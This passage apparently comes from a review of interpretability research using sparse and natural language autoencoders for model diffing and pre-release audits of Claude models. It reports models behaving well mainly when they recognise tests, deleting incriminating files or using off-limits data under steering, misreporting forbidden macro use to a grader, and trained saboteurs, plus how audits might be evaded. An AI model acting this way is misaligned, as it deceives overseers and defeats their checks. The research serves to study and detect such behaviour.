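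| Method | Headlines and clicks | Restaurant reviews and ratings | Speeches and party | Total out of 60 | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs was cheaper than NLParam and HypoGeniC, even though it used all 114,000 training excerpts from the speeches and the other two used only 20,000. Those two methods have a language model check hypotheses against every training text, while an SAE computes all of its features for a text in one inexpensive step. HypotheSAEs also did better on eight of nine measures in tests of recovering the topics that people had assigned to Wikipedia articles and congressional bills.

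The BERTopic result is relevant to the earlier suggestion that SAEs are much like clustering. BERTopic assigns each headline to a single group, usually by subject, whereas an SAE can give the same headline several labels, including one for its subject and one for its tone. This made a large difference on the headlines because the two versions in each pair are about the same article.

The comparison with language models is less conclusive. HypoGeniC used its default model, GPT-4o mini, to propose hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to write descriptions. The researchers also justify using an SAE partly because a language model can consider only a small number of examples at once, but newer models can handle many more.

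Hypotheses that pass the test can still be unsurprising, such as that reviews mentioning food poisoning have low ratings, or that speeches criticising Republican leaders tend to come from Democrats. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", presumably because Republicans controlled the Senate at the time and handled much of its routine business. HypoGeniC's hypotheses could be even less informative. They predicted review ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs' hypotheses did, but one of the strongest was that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience".

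Better evidence of discovery comes from comparisons with earlier studies of the same data. Batista and Ross had already used a language model to produce five hypotheses about the headlines. All 15 of the successful hypotheses from HypotheSAEs remained significant after the researchers controlled for those five. For the speeches, a longer run produced 33 significant hypotheses, and 28 remained significant after the researchers controlled for 300 telling phrases from an earlier study. The new hypotheses were easier to interpret. For example, the earlier study had linked the phrase "oil companies" to Democratic speakers, while the hypothesis from HypotheSAEs included the detail that the speaker was criticising the companies.

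The headlines come from experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article, so a difference in clicks is an effect of the headline. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so the regression cannot prove that mentioning surprise attracts readers. To test that, researchers would need to write new headlines that differ only in whether they mention surprise.

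Social scientists have begun to build on the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for variables the researcher already knows about. This could help exclude patterns like the one involving Senate procedure. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes generating a very large number of hypotheses and testing them with statistical tests designed for that many.

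### What people reward in chatbots

Developers train reward models on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one people preferred. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to find which properties people preferred in seven such datasets. They subtracted the embedding of one answer from that of the other and trained an SAE on the result, much as the difference SAE is trained on the difference between two models' activations. Each SAE had only 32 features, about four of which were active for an average pair. A feature's value could be positive or negative, depending on which answer had more of the property the feature represents.

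For each feature j, they estimate its effect on people's choices:

Pr(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βzⱼ + γℓ)

Here zⱼ is the feature's strength, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Including ℓ prevents a general preference for longer answers from showing up as a preference for something else.

The largest effect in data from LMArena, a site where users vote between the answers of two chatbots, was a preference against refusals. Answers that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often. The feature's strongest examples were pairs in which one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often produced unsafe content. Raters for HH-RLHF, another widely used dataset, had the opposite preference, and answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 points less often. Developers who combine the two datasets may therefore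 be training a model on contradictory preferences.

The researchers then tested whether the votes against refusals affect a trained model. They took the 1,000 LMArena pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and other scores stayed about the same. This is stronger confirmation than a correlation with votes because it shows that these pairs cause much of the low accuracy on safety questions.

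The finding may not have required an SAE. Earlier work had shown that training on LMArena data makes models less safe. Zeng and co-authors had also found, by prompting language models and clustering their output, that many of the site's votes conflict with safety. Inverse Constitutional AI, another method based on language models, proposes principles from individual pairs of responses and groups them into a short list, but it missed the preference. When each method supplied ten hypotheses for each of five datasets, 43 of the SAE's 50 were significant, compared with 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. With both sets in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. Each method therefore found preferences that the other missed, and the SAE's were usually more specific.

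The SAE clearly outperformed simpler ways of breaking down the same embeddings. On average, 19.6 of its 32 features had descriptions that matched them reliably, compared with 4.9 for principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which data vary most.

Even a reliable description can mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. It seems unlikely that the raters simply did not care about the environment, since three-quarters of them placed themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

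### Comparing the answers of different models

HypotheSAEs and the preference study both need an outcome to predict. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a toolkit that needs only the texts. Their reader model is Llama 3.3 70B, with the Goodfire SAE that AuditBench also used. For each text, they record the greatest strength that feature i reaches at any token:

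vᵢ = max over tokens t of fᵢ(t)

If vᵢ is above zero, the text gets that feature's label. To compare two datasets, the researchers take each label and subtract the share of texts that have it in one dataset from the share in the other. They relabel the 200 features with the largest differences, and a language model condenses the new labels into at most ten hypotheses. A language model judge then checks every text for each hypothesised property.

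The Goodfire SAE has 65,536 features, but the researchers found labels for only 61,521. They suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features, which an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour would especially want.

In one experiment, the researchers compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts and found that it clarified ambiguities more often than any of the others. For instance, when a user posed a riddle about a carton of eggs and then asked about a basket, Grok-4 pointed out that nobody had mentioned a basket and worked through several possible meanings. The size of the gap depends on how the hypothesis is worded. The main results give 20 percentage points for clarifying ambiguities, while the full list gives 46 points over GPT-5 for asking the user for more context.

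The SAE found the clarifying-question pattern without anyone specifying it in advance, and the judge confirmed it without using the SAE. However, the judge checked the same answers that had suggested the hypothesis, so there was no held-out test. A gap of 20 or 46 points is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 1,000 answers. Smaller gaps are less certain, and the researchers counted any hypothesis with a gap above one point as valid, including the hypothesis that Gemini 2.5 Pro agrees sarcastically more often than other models, which had a gap of 1.2 points.

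Jiang and colleagues compared the SAE with two methods in which a language model reads the answers to each prompt, lists the differences, and summarises or clusters them. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average. When they compared one model with nine others, more of the SAE's hypotheses passed the judge's check. In two-way comparisons, the pass rates were similar, and the SAE's hypotheses covered about as many answers or slightly fewer.

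The SAE also used fewer tokens:

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model and its original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| One model with and without a notice that it is being tested or deployed | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

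The saving is greatest in the first row because the reader model processes each answer only once, and the researchers can reuse the resulting features in every comparison. The language models had to process the answers again each time. With two datasets, the saving is about twofold, which may not matter much to a developer checking an important release. These totals also exclude the cost of training the SAE, which Goodfire had already paid.

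An even simpler alternative did well on tests where the researchers knew the true difference between two sets of texts. They gave GPT-5 both sets and asked for one sentence on the main difference. GPT-5 also scored each sentence, giving it 1 if it matched the true difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was unrelated. The sentences averaged 0.90 on descriptions of films from different genres and 0.78 on answers rewritten in different tones. The SAE scored 0.75 and 0.80, with the advantage that the scoring considered its top five features but only one sentence from GPT-5.

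### Unexpected correlations

The toolkit can also look for properties that tend to occur together in a dataset. It measures this by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often features i and j appear in the same text with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI = ln(p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j))) / (−ln p(i, j))

Suppose two features each fire in 20 of 1,000 texts. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.4 texts on average. If they occur together in 10, their normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is ln(0.01/0.0004) / (−ln 0.01) = 3.22/4.61, or about 0.70 out of a maximum of 1. Most high scores are uninteresting because they reflect obvious associations, such as texts about dogs mentioning pets. The researchers therefore keep only high-NPMI pairs whose labels have little in common.

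To test this, the researchers added ten invented texts to 990 ordinary ones. In one version, the invented texts were in Croatian and full of emojis. The SAE recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations found them inconsistently, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. An SAE has an advantage here because it checks every pair of features and the order of the texts doesn't affect it.

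The researchers then searched 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts tended to occur with features for hope in the answers. When the researchers read the examples, they found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which the dataset's creators had told a language model to include.

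Next, the researchers wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, while Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it. Tulu 3 was most likely to use it when a problem had several parts and involved a named character. It sometimes used it even when such a prompt asked for code.

This is among the clearest discoveries made with an SAE. Nobody was looking for the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the researchers traced it to its source and confirmed its effect on the model with new prompts. Their language model baseline missed the correlation. Counting repeated phrases, which they did not try, would probably have found the phrase, but it would not have shown that named characters and multi-part questions help to trigger it.

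In a related search, the researchers compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, looking for pairs of properties, one in the prompt and one in the answer, whose correlation had grown with each generation. One pair was roleplay in the prompt and personified objects in the answer. The researchers tested this pair with 185 roleplay prompts they wrote themselves. Newer models personified objects more, and GPT-5 did so almost every time.

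The toolkit's search function requires a query, so it is less relevant to discovery, but it could help an auditor follow up a lead. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the SAE search returned a text that was stuck in a loop, while an ordinary embedding search returned a text about repetitive loops.

### A direct test against a language model

Jiang and colleagues had built their own baselines, and a better language model method might have closed the gap. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), which shares a co-author, Neel Nanda, with the earlier paper. They collected two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, and gave the answers to two pipelines.

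In the first pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. The researchers replace the models' names with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference. They then embed and cluster the differences, and Gemini turns each cluster into one hypothesis. The hypothesis names the model that most of the differences in the cluster apply to. If fewer than 65% apply to the same model, the researchers discard the cluster.

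The second pipeline follows Jiang and colleagues, with two main changes. The reader model receives the prompt as well as the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" The pipeline also produces 40 hypotheses instead of ten. Gemini rewords them to match the style of the first pipeline's hypotheses, so that the wording does not reveal which pipeline they came from.

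The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 further prompts. For each pair of answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which model showed the hypothesised behaviour more, or whether neither did. The researchers withheld which model the hypothesis had named and randomised the order of the answers.

### Scoring a hypothesis

Kempf and colleagues separate two questions that earlier work had combined. Frequency f is the share of pairs in which the judge sees the behaviour in either answer. Accuracy a is the share of those pairs in which the hypothesis names the right model. The earlier kind of score subtracts the share of wrong pairs from the share of right ones, which gives

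score = f × (2a − 1)

One hypothesis was that a particular model gives harmful advice. The judge saw this behaviour in 17 of the 500 pairs (a frequency of 3.4%), and the hypothesis identified the right model in all 17 (an accuracy of 100%), giving a combined score of 0.034. A hypothesis that applied to every pair but was right only 51.7% of the time would get the same score, since 1 × (2 × 0.517 − 1) = 0.034.

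These two results mean very different things to an auditor. Guessing by coin toss would get 17 out of 17 right about once in 131,000 attempts, but it would often get at least 51.7% of 500 pairs right. Rare behaviour can also matter most, and ranking hypotheses by the combined score would put harmful advice below many harmless differences in style.

Language models also rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interest and for abstraction. A claim about particular punctuation marks is at the bottom of the abstraction scale, and a claim about how a model reasons is near the top. These ratings are more subjective, and the researchers trust them mainly for comparing hypotheses.

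### What the two pipelines found

The first pair of models was Qwen2.5 7B and a version with emergent misalignment, which researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The second was two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Some of the hypotheses were:

| Model | Hypothesis | Pipeline | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 3.4% | 100% |
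| Misaligned Qwen | Gives harmful or counter-intuitive advice, often as an overly simple or confident solution | SAE | 17.2% | 96.5% |
| Misaligned Qwen | Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Misaligned Qwen | Invents facts | Language model | 39.1% | 71.3% |
| Misaligned Qwen | Promotes aggressive growth strategies and uses more pronouns that refer back | SAE | 3.4% | 82.4% |
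| Newer Gemini | Uses tables to organise information | Language model | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Newer Gemini | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters to make tables | SAE | 9.2% | 95.7% |
| Newer Gemini | Uses more mathematical symbols and units | SAE | 18.8% | 78.7% |

Given ordinary conversations and no hints, both pipelines found that the Qwen model gave harmful advice. The SAE pipeline's hypothesis applied to five times as many pairs as the other pipeline's and was nearly as accurate, though its broader wording explains at least some of the difference in coverage.

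Only the language model pipeline reported that the misaligned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68.1 tokens compared with 495.8. The SAE pipeline probably missed this partly because it records only whether a feature fires anywhere in an answer, and no label directly measures length. Counting words is enough to find this difference, so an auditor should probably do that before using either pipeline.

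The researchers confirmed the findings for the two Gemini releases by searching the answers for formatting. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented these changes. Both pipelines found the increase in tables, but only the SAE pipeline explicitly reported the increase in mathematical notation.

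Overall, the two pipelines' hypotheses were similar in accuracy and frequency and about equally interesting, with average interest ratings between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5. They differed most clearly in abstraction, where the language model's hypotheses averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 across model pairs and the SAE's between 2.4 and 3.5. The SAE's hypotheses often described a behaviour by its most visible effect on the text. For example, one hypothesis about harmful advice was that the model used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences encouraging harmful actions. An auditor could infer the underlying problem from this, but the language model had stated it directly.

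Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge and had also written the language model pipeline's lists of differences. This may have made that pipeline look slightly better, because the model would probably miss some of the same things in both roles. The judge's figure for tables was close to the researchers' own count, but tables are easy to recognise.

Jiang and colleagues also found little difference between the methods when comparing two models. Their SAE did best when they compared one model with many others, but Kempf and colleagues did not repeat that test or measure costs. The case for an SAE is therefore strongest for repeated searches of large collections and for patterns in formatting or wording. For a single comparison between two models, a language model did about as well and gave answers that were easier to use.

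The researchers also tried a method that finds the tokens where two models' predictions disagree most, has both models continue from there, and asks a language model to explain how the continuations differ. This method uses neither an SAE nor a list of differences. It mostly found differences in formatting, such as one model using heading marks where the other used bold text.

### The assumption that neither pipeline found

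The third pair was Gemma 2 9B and a version that researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is female. Both pipelines missed this assumption. They instead reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself, which were real but only side effects of the training.

Kempf and colleagues checked whether the answers to the WildChat prompts had contained the behaviour at all. The fine-tuned model showed it when asked what to wear to a wedding, but a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to elicit it. The researchers collected 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both the original and the fine-tuned model. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed the user was female, and the two rates did not differ significantly. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

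The fault was therefore in the prompts, and no method that reads only the answers could have compensated. The SAE pipeline had no advantage here because its features came from the reader model, not from Gemma. The researchers think that access to Gemma's own activations might have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this. They also suggest choosing prompts that would elicit such assumptions, but an auditor would already have to suspect that gender matters to write prompts about it.

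## Checks on production models before release

Most auditing experiments so far have used flaws that researchers planted, so they could check every answer. A developer about to release a model can't check answers this way, because any flaws arose by accident. Developers look for flaws mainly by testing how the model behaves, and they publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Since 2025, Anthropic has also examined the internals of several models before release, at first with SAEs and later with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) as well.

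### Features about being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, describes an audit that the company believed was the first of its kind on a leading model. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, which is a copy of the model saved partway through its later training. After checking that the SAE worked on other snapshots, they ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same texts and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen between the two.

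Some of the texts were honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone whose emails it can read. Several features related to fake or artificial content were among the ten that had risen most on the honeypots. The table gives their ranks, with a dash for ranks outside the top ten.

| Feature | General honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
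|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

Many other features in these lists concerned formatting, such as colons in data files, and the researchers had replaced the automatic labels of all four features in the table with their own. Seeing a pattern therefore took some judgement, and would have been easier for people who already suspected that the model recognised tests.

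Anthropic gives two reasons for investigating further: the SAE result, and the model's increasingly frequent remarks during training that it was being tested. By the end of training, the model made such remarks in more than 80% of its responses to one set of honeypots. Anyone reading the responses could have formed the same hypothesis that the SAE result suggested.

The SAE did provide evidence that the responses could not. On the general honeypots, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, so the increase cannot be a by-product of the model's own remarks. However, these scenarios closely resembled ones that Anthropic had used in training, so part of the increase may reflect familiarity with that kind of text.

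A method without an SAE pointed the same way. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the differences between two models' predictions. If a new model gives a token the score s and an older model gives it r, the method samples from

s + α(s − r)

With α = 1, a token that scores 3 in the new model and 2 in the old one gets a score of 4. Amplifying the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 made remarks about tests more common and often moved them earlier in the response. It also made the model blunter, which Anthropic attributes to its efforts to reduce flattery.

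The SAE comparison produced one lead that the model's remarks would not have suggested. On questions about the model's opinions, the feature that fell most was one for AI self-reflection. Anthropic suggests that training may have made the model less inclined to reflect on itself. The researchers also found no increase in features for deception or secrecy, but they caution that this does not rule out deception.

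### Steering the model away from the idea of a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. To see how far this applied to Sonnet 4.5, the researchers steered it away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, including the four in the table. The other four were differences between the model's activations on pairs of short prompts. For example, one was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

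On 100 honeypot prompts, the model never misbehaved without steering. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often, and steering away from some also made it misbehave. The highest misbehaviour rate was 8–9%, and for most directions the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so general damage from steering probably doesn't explain the effect. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts without steering, which is more than the newer model did with any direction.

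Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent on a set of research sabotage prompts but stayed at zero on the financial crimes prompts. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, steering away from the "fake or suspicious content" feature led the model to use data marked off limits while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests.

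To see whether the features also mattered without steering, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot and checked whether the four features in the table predicted its behaviour. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features separated good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance, so they seem to play a small part in ordinary behaviour.

The SAE was not essential to these experiments. The directions from pairs of prompts also reduced remarks about tests, and one of them produced an example in which the model deleted incriminating files. In the longer conversations, at least two directions increased several kinds of misbehaviour: the "fake or suspicious content" feature and the direction from the fictional and real scenario prompts. Someone who already suspected that the model recognised tests could have written those prompts without training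 an SAE.

### SAEs and NLAs in later system cards

Anthropic kept using SAEs after Sonnet 4.5. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has sections on unsupervised model diffing, monitoring chosen features and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, describes an SAE for Claude Mythos Preview (released in April 2026) with features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic's researchers used gradients to pick out the features that affected the model's behaviour.

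Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied NLAs to Mythos Preview. In one training task, the instructions forbade macros, but the model used one anyway and added a line of code stating that it had not. They report that the NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader whom the line might mislead, although the model had written nothing about grading. They then gave Opus 4.6 a toy task in which a user asked for an odd number and the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference, it gave odd numbers much more often.

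NLAs can also measure how often a model recognises a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each Opus 4.6 response and counted the response as test-aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's responses never mentioned a test. The rate was 4% on ordinary coding sessions, all from two conversations about designing evaluations.

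By November 2026 this kind of measurement had become routine. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. For that card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a second model then scored how far awareness of a test had shaped the audited model's choices. It gave high scores to 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The scoring rules that cheema quotes refer to "readouts", which could mean SAEs, NLAs or both.

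Scoring a concept chosen in advance is monitoring, not discovery, whatever tool is used. The score also doesn't show how the model would behave if it did not recognise the test. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 were an attempt to estimate this, but cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no such estimate.

### Two findings from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. This was noticeable without interpretability tools, but the cause was unclear. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

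Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in five conversations, each involving a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the model's reply long before the model began to write it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to keep representing the user as someone whose native language was not English.

The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. The model would then have learned to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. They searched the data and found such examples. The NLA had helped them identify a specific cause they could check, though retraining without those examples would be a stronger test.

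The other finding began when an automated auditor found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored its tools' results. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

The model's use of 491 instead of the tool's answer could be seen as dishonesty or as a harmless correction. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

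They tested this explanation with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a response. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, these features contributed more to it than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result. Here the NLA generated the hypothesis and the SAE helped confirm it, whereas defenders of SAEs usually recommend them for generating hypotheses. The graph shows where the number came from, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model meant to hide the discrepancy.

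### Guessing the causes without a tool

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked whether anyone needed an NLA to think of these explanations. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to a language model and asked for its five best hypotheses, repeating this ten times. They used Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training ended before the NLA results came out. The table shows how many of the ten attempts included the published cause.

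| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in another language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreporting a tool's result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer despite correct working | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The last behaviour came from a model that had memorised a mathematics problem with the wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had suspected this before using an NLA. The rhyme is a weak test because Lindsey and co-authors had already published that finding, which may have been in the models' training data.

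The descriptions may also have made the task easier, because their writers knew the causes and, even without stating them, could have included the telling details and left out distractions. Still, two of these models could propose the translation error from the behaviour alone, and a developer with the training data could then have looked for it. The NLA may have saved time by making one hypothesis stand out, but someone without it could have come up with the same hypothesis.

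Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can find an approximate explanation for almost any odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the harder task is identifying the right guess. They accept that interpretability tools may still help generate hypotheses when nobody has noticed a behaviour yet, such as when scanning many transcripts or looking for a fine-tuned model's quirk.

### Finding saboteurs from transcripts

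An audit in January 2026 tested how much a person can find without looking at a model's internals. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three that would sabotage work for Anthropic and two that were benign. They then ran a light version of Anthropic's usual audit. Petri, an automated auditor that invents scenarios and plays them out with a model, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions.

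Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97%, and below 50% for each benign model. On its own, the automated auditor flagged only the saboteur with the most blatant behaviour.

The automated auditor had already collected the evidence against the other two. It almost always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts but left it out of the overall report. The two models' average scores also hardly differed from those of the benign models. All five models behaved erratically at times, which hid a few clear cases among thousands of transcripts. Bowman found these cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those that Petri had rated as bizarre. AuditBench's agents also often failed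 to use good evidence that their tools had produced.

This was easier than an open-ended search because Bowman knew he was looking for saboteurs. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model would be much harder to catch if its sabotage looked like honest mistakes, or if it behaved well whenever it recognised an audit. Internals might help more with such models, but the team did not test this.

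### Explaining ordinary behaviour with CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues' main project, CHIVE, searches for behaviours that nobody planted, using only a model's inputs and outputs. It runs the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour.

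An agent then tries to find the cause by editing the prompt. It makes 5 to 15 edits. After each edit, another model answers the same question about a fresh set of responses. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in Claude fees.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared in 57% of responses. The error persisted when the agent removed the surrounding code, so the input names apparently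 caused it.

CHIVE meets most of the conditions for discovery, because nobody specifies the behaviour in advance and the edits test each explanation directly. However, it needed human guidance on what counts as interesting. With only written criteria, the screening model flagged dull and repetitive behaviours, so the researchers had to revise its instructions many times and supply a pool of 185 examples. Other researchers have since used CHIVE in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), running it on 4,000 prompts to produce training data.

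### No gain from reading activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three interpretability tools. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation with Gemma and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points in the true cases and by at most 15 in the false ones. The false cases were also plausible, because the investigating agent had thought them worth testing.

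Some predictors could also use a tool up to five times. With the SAE, they chose up to 32 tokens each time and saw the labels of the 15 strongest features at each token. The NLA described the activations at up to 32 tokens, and the activation oracle answered questions about a passage. The researchers did not allow steering, since changing the model's activations would come close to running the experiment.

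The scores below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With SAE | With NLA | With activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.654 | 0.784 |

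No tool improved any predictor's score, and the SAE and NLA clearly lowered Gemini's. The researchers got the same result with Qwen3 8B as the model under study, with more or fewer uses of each tool, and with a reasoning model. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool, but this didn't help.

The tools did change the predictors' answers. After using the SAE, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 13% of the true cases and 8% of the false ones, but the corrections and new errors roughly cancelled out. The tools mostly made it more likely to predict that an edit would make no difference. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not.

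In one example, the NLA's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor took his fame as the reason for the choice and wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

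The tools' outputs usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but they almost never connected the two. The NLA's output described one as causing the other in only 3 of 479 cases where the edit mattered. A planted quirk can show up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, but the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt.

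Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. These models did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. A different model trained on the same data predicted the changes just as well, so the original models showed no sign of drawing on private knowledge of their internals.

### What the result means for system cards

This experiment tested whether the tools help to choose between hypotheses after someone has noticed a behaviour and proposed a cause. An SAE that fails this test could still be useful for suggesting what to investigate, but the result is a reason not to use SAE features to confirm a cause without a further experiment.

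In a companion post, Karvonen and colleagues explain why they think the result does not refute Anthropic's use of such tools in system cards. Anyone who can run a model can test an edit directly, but auditors tend to use these tools when they have no such test. CHIVE's behaviours are simpler than those in system cards, which include writing code to fool a grader, and more complex behaviour may leave clearer traces in a model's activations. Auditors can focus on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising. They also often want to know what a model represented, such as whether it recognised that it was being tested, and this can matter even if that recognition did not cause the behaviour.

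They do not think the result supports that use either. If a tool fails on simple behaviours whose causes can be checked, there is little reason to trust it on harder ones. Claims about what a model believed also tend to imply that the belief caused the behaviour. For example, a finding that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed the restriction without that belief.

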